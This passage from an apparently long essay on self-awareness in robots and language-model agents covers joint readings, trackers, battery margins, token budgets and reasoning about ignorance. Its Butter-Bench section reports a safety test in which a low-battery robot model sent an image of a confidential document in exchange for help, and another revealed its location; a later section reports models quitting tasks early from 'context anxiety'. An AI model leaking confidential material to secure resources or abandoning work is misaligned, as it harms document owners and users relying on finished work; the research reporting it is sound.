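From time to time, the reasoning part selects a control law *Hᵢ*, a fixed procedure for turning readings into motor commands:

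*u(t) = Hᵢ(z(t))*

The control law then runs by itself until it reaches a stopping condition. This is where the robot uses joint readings. A law that keeps the arm steady may use hundreds of them a second, and a sentence about any one of them would be out of date before the robot had inferred anything from it.

A robot can still depend on its joint readings even if it keeps them out of working awareness. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a small learned controller for a simulated arm completed only 2% of long tasks without joint readings. When the researchers restarted failed attempts from just before the grasp, the controller succeeded in 94.4% of them with joint readings and 5.6% without.

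Giving the readings to the part of the system that interprets instructions helps less. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) compares ways of supplying them to a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Without the readings, the model succeeded on 54.6% of attempts across 45 tasks. The best of five methods added the readings to the prompt, using about 66 tokens, and raised success to 57.7%. No method was best for every kind of task. In *AnchorVLA4D* (2026), adding joint readings raised success in simulation from 40.6% to 51% but lowered it from 60% to 50% when a real robot opened a drawer. The paper attributes the drop to the model memorising movements from the readings instead of using the camera images. Neither model reasons in sentences, so these results are only indirect evidence about awareness.

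Some process has to reduce the readings to a form the agent can reason with. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues worked with a wheeled robot whose laser scanner measures 529 distances in each sweep (*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, 2025). They divided the surroundings into eight directions and kept only the distance to the nearest obstacle in each. This summary is sensible for avoiding collisions, but it discards the gaps between obstacles. The delivery robot could reduce its readings further, to a sentence such as "the door frame is close on the left" when a distance falls below some limit.

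### Kuipers's trackers

Eight fixed directions can't follow a particular person across a room. For that, Kuipers proposed trackers. A tracker is a set of pointers into the sensor stream that keeps a symbol matched to the changing image of one thing. In his notation, tracker *k* takes in the whole stream and puts out a symbolic description:

*mₖ(t) = τₖ(z(t))*

Here is how one would work if somebody stepped into the corridor ahead of the delivery robot:

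1. Movement in the camera image triggers a new tracker. The robot's reasoning can also create one, for example when it decides to look for Mike.
2. The tracker binds to a region of the image that fits the concept of a person. Reasoning now has a name for that person, say *Person7*, and can use it in sentences such as *Holds(InCorridor(Person7), s)*.
3. As the person walks, the tracker keeps its pointers on the right part of the image. It may have subordinate trackers for the head, arms and legs.
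4. If the robot needs to know the colour of the person's jacket, it takes a sample from the image at that place. It does not have to store the colour in advance.
5. If a pillar hides the person, the tracker predicts where they will reappear and tries for a while to find them again.

If the robot then recognises the face, it can add *Person7 = Mike* and apply everything it knows about Mike to the person in front of it. The fourth step saves the most room in awareness, because the robot keeps only the name there and can get the details from the world when it needs them.

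Trackers can also follow the robot's own location, for example within a room. Kuipers suggested that these trackers could run in the background with little or no attention. The delivery robot could then check at any moment whether it is outside room 305, without keeping a sentence about its position in working awareness on the way.

The proposal has a large gap, however, because it does not settle which trackers' descriptions the robot should attend to. Kuipers assigned that choice to a single function, *Update*, and acknowledged in a footnote that it covers several large issues, including how the robot manages attention. He was mainly arguing that a robot built this way would really be conscious, but a designer can use trackers without accepting that claim.

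A tracker can also lock onto the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, put mirrors around the workspace of simulated robot arms. All five control systems they tested succeeded less often, with average drops of between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points. Some of the robots reached for reflections. On a mirrored tabletop, one system's success rate fell from 66.7% to 4.2%. The language model GPT-6 Astra had the smallest average drop, but its success rate on that tabletop still fell from 65% to 47.5%. To check whether the robots were failing because they hit the glass, Liu and colleagues replaced the upright mirrors with plain panels of the same shape for two of the systems. At least half of the failures that occurred only with mirrors involved no contact with either surface. Many lifts have mirrored walls, so a delivery robot needs some way to avoid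 mistaking its reflection for another robot.

### Robots that learn their own shape

The rule about doorways depends on the robot having accurate beliefs about its own shape. Manufacturers usually supply a fixed model of the body, which becomes wrong if a part bends. A robot that can learn the model can also correct it when this happens.

The survey *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) describes an early example by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson from 2006. Their four-legged machine searched for its own structure by comparing what its sensors registered during real movements with what a simulator predicted for the same movements. A later model from Lipson's group, described in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021), instead represents which parts of space the body occupies in a given posture, accurate to about 1% of the workspace.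 It needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras.

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; journal version February 2025) describes a robot arm that learned a model of its own body using one ordinary camera. The arm, which had four joints, moved through its range of postures while the camera took 12,000 pictures. Neural networks trained on 10,000 of these learned to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space at a given set of joint angles. The robot then used the model to plan paths around obstacles whose positions it already knew. When the researchers fitted a bent part, the predictions no longer matched the camera images, but further training on pictures of the damaged arm made them match again.

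The whole model (333 kilobytes in this case) can therefore stay outside working awareness and supply it with two kinds of sentence. One answers a question, such as whether the arm would hit the door frame if it swung left. The other alerts the robot that its arm is no longer the shape it believes it to be. The alert is more valuable, because a robot that doesn't know its arm is bent has no reason to ask.

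It is not yet clear how well this would work in an office. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that the method depends on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and adds a step to process cluttered, noisy images. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit the images well and still have the joints wrong. Their model represents the axis of each joint explicitly. When it predicted where the tip of a real arm would be, its median error was 6.4 mm. The median for a standard model was 11.7 mm, even after calibration.

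A robot can also investigate its body on purpose. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026), legged robots make movements solely to reveal properties such as total mass. This is deliberate observation in McCarthy's sense. The delivery robot could similarly lift a parcel slightly to estimate its weight before setting off.

### Can a language model tell what body it has?

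Language models now control robots with some success. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first of 43 systems on a simulated benchmark, completing 22.5% of tasks against 19.3% for the runner-up. It completed only 4% of the tasks that needed precision, while the runner-up completed nearly 17%. This fits a division of labour in which the language model selects the actions and another system handles the fine movements. The model needs information about the body it is controlling whether or not the work is divided this way.

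Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether a model could work out what body it had and where it was. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, the sensor data from their wheeled robot and avoided technical words that would reveal the answer. At each step, the model estimated what it was, how big it was, how it moved and where it was, then carried a summary forward to the next step. Its first answer was a "static sensing unit", but it later settled on a mobile indoor robot. Its answers about what it was scored an average of 3.27 out of 5.

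Without the camera, that average fell to 1.66, and the model usually identified itself as a hovering inspection drone. Without the memory of earlier estimates, its scores swung between 0 and 5 from one step to the next. Removing the wheel sensors, the laser scanner or the accelerometer made little difference, apparently because the other sensors supplied much the same information.

These scores are generous, since the same kind of model graded the answers and a plausible answer could score well. The model's average estimate of the robot's width was 34 cm, but the actual width was 58 cm. A robot relying on that estimate would try to drive through a 50 cm gap. A designer who knows the robot's dimensions should supply them to the model.

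Colour is a simpler property to infer. Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, hid the colour of a simulated body from the model controlling it. The model had to find a mirror, use it to work out the body's colour and go to the matching cube. The table gives success rates for three of the eight models. In the last condition there were no cubes, and the model only had to state the body's colour.

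| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror available | 91% | 71% | 52% |
| No mirror | 52% | 14% | 19% |
| Mirror, but a text gives the wrong colour | 14% | 43% | 52% |
| Mirror, with other agents in the room | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| Mirror partly hidden | 48% | 14% | 24% |

Without the mirror, the models had no evidence about their colour, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a colour in every run. The model in the third row saw the mirror in every run, yet one false sentence about its body cut its success from 91% to 14%. A wrong sentence in awareness can therefore do more harm than a missing one, at least for some models.

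A model that knows what body it has may still fail to keep track of it. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models steer a simulated human body through houses to find a piece of furniture and, in about half the episodes, sit on it. The best model completed the whole sequence in 16.8% of the episodes that included sitting. The models seldom had trouble recognising the furniture, but in 68% of the episodes in which they found their target, they failed to reach it and stop. In a fifth of those failures, the model kept going after the body had arrived, and in another 14% it kept ordering the body forward while the body was stuck against an obstacle. When a model reached a seat but failed to sit on it, the most common mistake was sitting down with nothing underneath.

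The models received only camera images and a text history, with no signal for posture or contact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the real cause. Lengthening the history from 10 steps to 100 didn't help, but adding a checker did. When the model proposed to walk, the checker tested whether the path was clear, and when it proposed to stop, whether the body had arrived. Without the checker, the rate of reaching the target fell from 27% to 2%. Much like McCarthy's subawareness, the checker tests a fact about the body just when an action depends on it. However, it could also replace a bad action, which probably explains part of the gain.

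*Inhabitant* (2026) describes an agent that controls a simulated human body and receives written measurements of its body and the scene after each try. With Claude Opus 5.5 in control, the agent solved only two fewer tasks without these measurements, but it needed about 50% more tries and had roughly twice as many collisions. A count of solved tasks alone would therefore have greatly understated their value. Only the body measurements reduced missed grasps.

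An agent can still make bad decisions from accurate sentences, though. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave the older model o1 a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. It solved 80% of trials whether it got camera images or an exact description of the parts. It took more steps with the description, though, and still misread it about 5% of the time. A simple hand-written strategy solved every trial from the same description. With only ten trials per input type, the difference in steps may be chance, but the misreadings show that a designer has to test how an agent uses a sentence as well as whether the sentence is true.

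### The parcel and the grip

For the delivery robot, this evidence supports roughly the following choices.

| Fact | How it should enter awareness |
|---|---|
| The arm is holding the parcel | Automatically, and it stays while it is true |
| Mike is here; a trolley is coming | Automatically, through built-in observation |
| The arm no longer matches the body model | Automatically, as an alert |
| The robot's width; whether the arm is folded | When the robot considers a doorway or lift |
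| The robot's exact position | From a background tracker, when the robot needs it |
| Joint angles | Not at all, unless a movement keeps failing |
| Grip force | By a deliberate reading, after a slip |

The first and last rows concern the same gripper. "The arm is holding the parcel" affects many decisions. The robot can't press the lift button with that hand, it may be too wide for a doorway, and it should put off an order to fetch something else. On a normal delivery this fact changes only twice, at pickup and at handover. A force sensor taking 100 readings a second would produce 30,000 values on a five-minute trip, and hardly any would change what the robot should do.

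When the parcel starts to slip, the controller should first tighten the grip without reporting the slip in words. If the parcel keeps slipping, an alert should enter awareness, and the robot should read the grip force to help find out why. If the force is low, the gripper may be faulty. If the force is already as high as the parcel can stand, squeezing harder will crush it, so the robot should put it down and lift it from underneath.

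The closest experimental evidence comes from *META-Robot* (2026), in which a simulated robot had to lift a thin, rigid sheet lying flat on a table. The camera could not easily show whether the gripper had touched the sheet or the table. The robot succeeded 50% of the time without internal signals from its arm and 78% of the time with them. It used those signals at one step, to detect what it had touched.

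The main danger with "the arm is holding the parcel" is that it may stay in awareness after it stops being true. If the design adds the sentence when the gripper closes and removes it only when the gripper opens, the sentence will remain if the parcel falls while the gripper is closed. The robot may then go on to Mike's office with nothing to deliver, and the false colour in the mirror experiment suggests that seeing the empty gripper might not correct the error. The design should therefore keep the sentence only while a sensor detects the parcel's weight on the arm. Since that sensor can also fail, the robot should look at its gripper once before it phones Mike.

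## Internal variables: power, communication, memory and remaining budget

In the slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, McCarthy (2004) put battery level and available memory under "easy" self-awareness. They are easy because a cheap sensor or a counter supplies the number, but the agent still has to know whether the number is right, what it means for the current task and what to do about it.

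The roboticist Winfield (2012) counts a robot that monitors its battery as self-aware only if it also has a mechanism that reacts when the level gets too low, even if that mechanism only switches on a warning. This is a sensible minimum, but a robot that has to rearrange a delivery around its battery level must also be able to use the warning in its reasoning.

### What the robot can infer from silence

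In the first of McCarthy's two low-battery formulas, the machine knows that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. In the second, it knows that its battery may be low without its being aware of it, so it needs to check the battery level.

The first formula lets the robot draw a conclusion from the absence of a warning. If a low battery always puts a sentence in awareness and no such sentence is there, the battery is not low:

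*¬Aware(LowBattery(s)) → ¬LowBattery(s)*

The robot can therefore forget about its battery until it gets a warning. The second formula makes this inference invalid. It means only that in at least one possible situation the battery is low and the robot is unaware of it. The battery may be fine at the moment, and a warning still deserves attention.

Suppose, for illustration, that the delivery robot's battery has a 20% chance of being low by late morning. If its warning catches nine low batteries out of ten and never goes off falsely, the absence of a warning reduces that chance to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If the sensor is dead, the chance stays at 20%. Checking the battery may therefore be well worth the time when the sensor is dead, even if it would be a waste of time when the sensor works.

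The robot should also check independent evidence, such as the time since it left the charger, because reading the broken gauge again would give it no new information. If it uses 0.5 watt-hours (Wh) a minute and has been out for 40 minutes, it has used about 20 Wh.

Taken literally, the first formula covers every future situation, but no real sensor is that reliable. A robot should treat it as a default and drop it at the first sign of a fault. But a gauge with a broken wire sends no warnings, so a robot that relies on warnings alone will miss the fault. One remedy is for the gauge to send a signal every few seconds to a monitor outside awareness. If the signals stop, the monitor adds the sentence "the battery gauge is not responding" to awareness, and the robot starts checking its charge by other means. The monitor should also test whether the reading falls while the motors run, since a stuck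 gauge can keep sending the same number.

The radio link is a clearer case of this problem, because nobody can use a dead link to tell the robot that the link is down. If the mail room has sent nothing for ten minutes, there may be no new orders or the link may be down. To distinguish the two, the monitor can send test messages and raise an alert when the replies stop. Then the robot doesn't need to keep "the link is up" in awareness.

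### AutoCar1 and the need for interrupts

McCarthy's slides also show a warning leading to a decision. AutoCar1, a self-driving car, is taking John from his office to his home and is aware of doing so. On the way, it becomes aware that it is low on fuel. It is permanently aware that it must ask permission to stop for fuel, so it asks. In slightly simplified notation, part of this reads:

*Driving(I, John, Home) ∧ Aware(Driving(I, John, Home)) ∧ OccursBecomes(Aware(I, LowFuel(AutoCar1))) ∧ OccursBecomes(Want(I, StopAt(GasStation1)))*

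*OccursBecomes* marks an event in which something starts to be true. The sentence about the trip is in awareness from the start, and the sentence about fuel is added partway through. If the car had only the fuel sentence, it might turn into the filling station without telling its passenger.

The rule about permission may not need to be in awareness permanently. It matters only when the car considers stopping, so it could enter awareness then. McCarthy's arrangement is safer, though, because if considering a stop failed to bring up the rule, the car could stop without permission. The formula also uses both "I" and "AutoCar1". If a control room radios that AutoCar1 is low on fuel, the car can't act on the message unless it knows that it is AutoCar1.

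A computer carries out instructions in sequence, so a program that steers a car will keep steering, without checking the fuel, until it reaches an instruction to do something else. An interrupt makes the processor leave the sequence, run another program and then return. This is why McCarthy called an interrupt system, especially one with a clock, the main technical requirement for a computer to be aware of its own ongoing processes. He thought the human brain needs no such device because it doesn't carry out instructions in sequence, though some kind of interruption clearly happens there too.

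IBM announced an early interrupt system in the late 1950s at the urging of Boeing, which wanted to control a wind tunnel with a computer, and interrupts became standard in the mid-1960s. Their use for self-awareness has developed more slowly. In 2004, McCarthy wrote that programs started by clock interrupts already had a simple form of self-awareness, but that all the applications he knew of were trivial. One of his more ambitious ideas was a reasoning program that runs someone else's theorem prover, checks its intermediate results, and restarts it with tighter restrictions if too many of them are redundant.

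Language-model agents have coarser interrupts. The model usually reads new text only between steps, so a warning cannot reach it while a tool is running. An agent that starts a two-hour job will not learn that the job has used up its budget until the two hours are over, unless a program outside the model can stop the job.

### How low is low?

AutoCar1's formula leaves open how little fuel counts as low. For the delivery robot, the answer depends on how far it is from its charging dock. Suppose it uses 0.5 Wh a minute, its gauge may be wrong by 3 Wh in either direction, and the designer wants 1 Wh left in reserve on arrival. If the dock is *t* minutes away, the alert should go off when the gauge reads

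*0.5t + 3 + 1*

watt-hours. Twelve minutes from the dock that is 10 Wh, and two minutes away it is 5 Wh.

A fixed limit fails in one of these cases. With a 5 Wh limit, a robot twelve minutes from the dock may have only 2 Wh left when the alert goes off, so it will stop after four minutes, eight minutes short. With a 10 Wh limit, a robot working two minutes from the dock will go back ten minutes earlier than it has to.

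Expressing the limit as a percentage doesn't help. With 20% of a 50 Wh battery left, the robot must leave for the dock immediately if it is at one end of the building, but can carry on working if it is at the other. "I can only just reach the dock" is usable anywhere. A monitor outside awareness can work this out from the battery gauge and the background position tracker, so neither number has to enter awareness.

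The amount by which the gauge reading *g* exceeds the limit is the robot's margin:

*m = g − 0.5t − 4*

When the robot drives away from the dock, it loses 1 Wh of margin a minute, half of it from the battery and half because the trip home gets longer. When it drives towards the dock, the margin stays the same. An alert at zero margin is early enough only if the robot turns back at once. If it first spends four minutes on another errand without getting any closer, it uses another 2 Wh. If the gauge was also reading 3 Wh too high, the robot will stop two minutes short of the dock.

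So the robot also needs to make the comparison before it accepts an order. If Mike's office is nine minutes away and the dock is twelve minutes from there, the delivery takes 21 minutes of power, and the gauge should read at least 14.5 Wh at the start. If it reads 12 Wh, the robot can charge first and tell the mail room that the parcel will be late. The comparison is well suited to subawareness because it matters whenever the robot considers a trip and hardly ever otherwise.

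If the robot learns that its gauge has become less reliable, it can replace the 3 in the formula with a larger number and turn back sooner. A better gauge that cuts the error from 3 Wh to 1 Wh gives the robot four more minutes of work on each charge.

### When the dock fails

All of this assumes that the dock works. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose dock did not work. Researchers at the company Andon Labs put language models in control of a small wheeled robot and tested them on parts of an office errand, delivering butter. The model chose among tools for driving, taking photographs, sending messages and docking. It learned the battery level and whether the robot was docked by choosing to call a status tool. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials, while people operating the same robot remotely completed 95%.

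The incident happened earlier, while they were still developing the test. The robot's battery was running down, the dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, had instructions to redock. Its first replies were sensible. It reported that docking had timed out and that the battery was at 19% and not charging, and it suggested that a person check the dock's power and look for obstacles. Each message after that repeated the instruction to redock. By around the twentieth attempt, the model was producing pages of melodrama. In one reply it diagnosed the robot with "Docking anxiety, separation from charger", and in another it turned the failure into a musical.

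The model had plenty of facts about its power supply throughout. Even the musical included the voltage (14.11 V), the current (0.91 A, flowing out of the battery) and the timeout error. Combining them would have been more useful. At that voltage and current, the robot was using about 12.8 watts. If 19% of its battery came to 5 Wh, somebody had about 23 minutes to come and help. After the third failure, the control program could add a sentence saying that docking has failed three times with no change and giving the minutes of power left. The program should also stop repeating the order.

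This happened once, with an old model, and Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce it with newer ones, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge. The incident gave the researchers the idea for a safety test. They made the battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for an image of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to send one but revealed the laptop's location. They report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so it is unclear whether the low battery affected either response. A designer who tells an agent that it is running out of power should test what the agent will do to get more.

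### Counting tokens

An agent without a body can also run out of room in its context window, or of the tokens or tool calls its operator will pay for. Anthropic gave some Claude models an automatic count of their remaining context, explaining that a model without one is like a contestant on a cooking show with no clock. Most newer models don't get this count, but a designer can switch on a different one for them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as a running countdown of the tokens left for everything the model does in response to one request, including thinking and tool results.

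An agent can have plenty of memory left and almost no budget, or the reverse. Counting the budget takes some care, because the program that runs an agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step, but the budget countdown subtracts each piece of text only once. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 over three steps, even though the program sends the original request three times.

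The countdown can also be wrong. If the program replaces the old conversation with its own summary, the server has no record of how many tokens the agent used before that. Suppose the agent started with 128,000 tokens and has used 45,000. Unless the program supplies the correct remainder of 83,000, the count goes back to 128,000, and the model would then plan its work around a number that is 45,000 too high.

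Anthropic makes this countdown advisory, so a model may overrun it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A separate limit cuts off the output of any single step that gets too long. The countdown gives the model a chance to stop in an orderly way, as a low-battery alert does for a robot before a circuit cuts its motors.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses alerts instead of a continuous count. The agent gets a message each time it has used another tenth of its budget, and a single instruction to finish when it has used nine tenths. The alerts take up little room, but a fixed percentage has the same weakness as a fixed battery limit. The last tenth may be much more than the agent needs to write up its answer, or much less.

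A better alert would compare the remaining budget with what the rest of the task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) define budget awareness in roughly this way. At each step, the agent should predict upper and lower bounds on the budget it still needs, and raise an alert when it is unlikely to finish. They tested five leading agents in four environments and found that stronger agents were not reliably better at this, with a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its budget awareness.

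### Does knowing the budget help?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that showing agents their remaining budget helped them answer hard questions by searching the web. Each agent could make up to 100 calls to each of its two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. After every call, some agents got a notice of how many calls they had used and how many remained. Across three models and three tests, the notice raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 1 to 2.6 percentage points.

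The agents without the notice tended to stop too soon. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches when it could have made 100, and got 12.6% of the questions right. With the notice and a limit of ten calls per tool, it got 12.8% right and cost 31% less. But the notice came with advice on how to behave at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, which may explain part of the difference.

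Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated these possibilities with a placebo. Their agents repaired short faulty programs. At each turn, the model wrote a complete new version of the program and received the number of hidden tests that version passed. In the main experiment, the cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some agents got a sentence stating the budget, some got the placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length about being part of a batch of evaluations, and some got neither. Each row of the table covers 544 runs.

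| Condition | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| No cap, but a sentence stating a budget | 76.5% |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap and an unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap and a sentence stating the budget | 57.9% |

The cap hurt performance a lot, though it also cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Stating the budget seemed to help by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence, but it did 2.8 points worse than adding the unrelated sentence, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Updating the count at every turn didn't help either, since agents given the updates solved 58% of their tasks, against 58.7% for agents given an irrelevant line instead.

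This is a good reason to distrust any experiment that compares an agent given a new sentence with one given none. It doesn't show that budget information is useless, though. The repair agents had almost nothing to decide, because their next step was to write another version of the program however much budget remained. A search agent has to choose between looking further and answering now, and the number of calls left is directly relevant to that choice. Keeping a budget in awareness is of little use when no decision depends on it, as with "the battery is low" in a corridor without a charger. The main model was also a fairly small open one, and Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for leading models working on large software projects.

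### Finishing too early

An agent that is aware of a limit may also react to it too strongly. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Anthropic had trained the model to keep working until the end of its context, so the token count was having nearly the opposite of its intended effect.

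Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied the same behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They gave six models puzzles that fitted within their token limits and looked for reasoning that expressed concern about running out of tokens. Giving up for this reason accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

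The models overestimated the tokens their answers took by about 24% when they expressed this worry and underestimated them by 19% when they didn't. After allowing for the model and puzzle size, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in attempts in which they expressed the worry, and the correct answers among those attempts were 54% longer. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that the overestimates help cause the worry. But the models gave each estimate after finishing, so the worry may equally have inflated the estimates.

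Devin's model misjudged how much it had left, and the puzzle-solving models misjudged how much the job would take. These are the two quantities compared in the battery calculation. Either mistake makes the margin look smaller than it is, so correcting only the count of what is left may not be enough.

Training can reduce the problem. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model on correct solutions without such worry, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. On five-disk puzzles, the share of attempts containing the worry fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. When they trained the same model on all correct solutions, including those with the worry, its accuracy fell to 47%. That is a large drop, although there were only 30 puzzles of each size.

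Cognition's quicker remedy was to switch on a version of the model with a million-token window but cap its use at 200,000 tokens. The model behaved as if it had plenty of room and did not rush. This works by giving the agent a false belief about itself. But an agent that believes it has 800,000 tokens to spare has no reason to save its notes before it reaches the real limit, so the designer has to make sure that something else saves them.

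Anthropic first dealt with the early finishing by completely clearing the context window from time to time and starting a fresh agent with a written handover. Summarizing the conversation had not been enough for Sonnet 4.5. The behaviour had largely gone in the next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the resets, which its *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "dead weight" by that point. An agent's reaction to a fact about itself can change between models, so designers have to retest the reaction after each upgrade.

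Designers can also keep an agent from wrapping up too early without giving it a false token count. An agent that knows it has 20,000 tokens left has a reason to wrap up only if it also believes that its work ends when the tokens run out. In many systems the work continues, because the software summarizes the conversation and lets the agent carry on. Anthropic therefore suggests telling the model this in its instructions.

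## What the agent knows and does not know

The delivery robot needs Mike's number to phone him on arrival. It should check that it has the number before it sets off, so that it doesn't have to look for it at his door with the parcel in its arm. Moore (1985) uses nearly the same example in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* to explain how plans depend on knowledge. An agent may know that it must dial Smith's number to call Smith, and still not know what to do, because it doesn't know whether the number is 221-1111 or 221-1112. Conditional instructions also depend on knowledge. A robot told to hand over the parcel if Mike is in, and otherwise to leave it at reception, has to know whether he is in.

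No design can keep a full list of what the robot doesn't know. If telephone numbers have seven digits, there are ten million sentences of the form "Mike's number is *n*", and a robot without the number knows none of them to be true. For 200 employees, that makes two billion sentences about telephone numbers alone. Since a logical language can always form longer sentences, the complete list would be infinite. A full list of what the robot does know would be hopeless too, because it would include things the robot has never considered. Schubert, for example, imagines a robot replying that of course it knows cats don't have wings.

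The robot therefore has to generate sentences about what it knows and does not know when they are needed. When it considers phoning Mike, the question of whether it knows his number can enter awareness automatically, as the question about the phone line does, but answering it requires a deliberate observation. The answer "no" is useful because it gives the robot a reason to look elsewhere. In McCarthy's view, a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory and must look for the information outside.

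### Why "I don't know" is harder to prove

McCarthy expected a robot to conclude "I know the number" by straightforward deduction. If the robot retrieves the sentence "Mike's number is 555-0117", it knows the number. If it retrieves "the directory lists every employee's number" and "Mike is an employee", it can infer that it has a way to get the number.

When the robot says "I don't know Mike's number, and I can't work it out", it makes a claim about everything its beliefs imply. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If the robot's 50,000 sentences include both "the hatch is open now" and "the hatch is closed now", then "Mike's number is 555-0000" follows from them, and so does every other number. A proof that Mike's number doesn't follow from the robot's beliefs would therefore also prove that those beliefs are consistent.

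Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Perlis explains in *Autocircumscription* that, as a result, under very general conditions a consistent theory cannot prove that any given sentence is not one of its theorems. A robot that reasons only inside its own theory can therefore never prove that it doesn't know Mike's number, even when this is obvious to others.

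A program searching for a proof can stop when it finds one, but if no proof exists, it may search forever. No general method can determine in every case whether the search will end.

### Two models of the robot's facts

McCarthy's way around Gödel's theorem is to prove a slightly weaker claim, that *if* the robot's beliefs are consistent, Mike's number doesn't follow from them. He took this idea, called relative consistency, from Gödel. In 1940 Gödel showed that adding two disputed axioms to set theory creates no contradiction if set theory had none already. McCarthy thought the cases of most interest in AI would avoid the complications Gödel faced.

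Suppose the delivery robot has these facts about telephone numbers:

- Every employee has exactly one seven-digit number.
- Employees in different rooms have different numbers.
- Mike is in room 312 and Mary is in room 305.
- Mary's number is 555-0142.

A model of these facts is a way the world could be that makes them all true. Here are two, which agree about everything except Mike's number:

| | Mike's number | Mary's number |
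|---|---|---|
| Model A | 555-0117 | 555-0142 |
| Model B | 555-0163 | 555-0142 |

In model A, the sentence "Mike's number is 555-0163" is false although all the robot's facts are true, so that sentence doesn't follow from the facts. Model B shows the same for 555-0117, and any other number is wrong in both models. So none of the ten million sentences follows from the robot's facts. The robot does know that Mike's number differs from Mary's, because no model of its facts gives Mike her number, 555-0142.

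The robot can't be certain that its 50,000 sentences have a model, because that would amount to knowing that they are consistent. But it can reason that if they do have one, changing Mike's number in it to one that nobody else has would leave all its other beliefs true, as long as none of them restricts Mike's number. The result would be a second model that disagrees with the first about the number. To check that condition, the robot needs to examine only the sentences that bear on Mike's number, which it can find with an index.

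The argument fails, as it should, when the robot has enough information to work out Mike's number. If the robot also believes that Mike's number is Mary's with the last two digits swapped, it can infer that the number is 555-0124. It can't build the second model, because changing Mike's number would make the belief about the swapped digits false.

McCarthy (1997) defines ignorance of a value in the same way in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*. A person doesn't know a value if, for all they know, the world could be one in which it is different. Learning a fact removes the worlds in which that fact is false. Once the robot has read Mike's number in the directory, only the models with that number are left.

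Perlis turned this kind of argument into a rule that a program can apply. In simplified notation, it is

*A[Z] ∧ ¬W[Z] → ¬K(W[P])*

*A[P]* stands for the agent's axioms, which use some predicate *P*, *W[P]* is the sentence the agent is asking about, and *K* means "I have concluded". If the agent replaces *P* with some other condition *Z*, and the axioms still hold but the sentence is false, the agent may infer that it hasn't concluded the sentence.

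In 1984 McCarthy asked Perlis how an agent can decide that it doesn't know whether Ronald Reagan is sitting or standing. Perlis later applied the rule to this puzzle. The agent believes that Bill is seated, that Sue is not, that everyone is either seated or standing but not both, and that Reagan is neither Bill nor Sue. If "seated" means "is Bill", all these beliefs hold and Reagan is not seated, so the agent doesn't know that he is seated. If "seated" means "is anyone but Sue", the beliefs still hold but Reagan is not standing, so the agent doesn't know that he is standing either.

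Perlis proved that adding the rule to a consistent theory that doesn't mention *K* never creates a contradiction. The rule can't detect every case of ignorance, because the agent may fail to find a suitable *Z*, but Perlis thought it might handle most cases that matter in common-sense reasoning. The "if" in McCarthy's weaker claim seems a minor drawback, because a robot with a hidden contradiction about its hatch is still right, for practical purposes, to look up Mike's number.

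### Why the number has to be a concept

So far "Mike's number" has stood for two different things. *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (McCarthy, 2000) separates them using a distinction from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The phrase stands for the digits in "Pat dials Mike's number" and for the concept of Mike's number in "Pat knows Mike's number."

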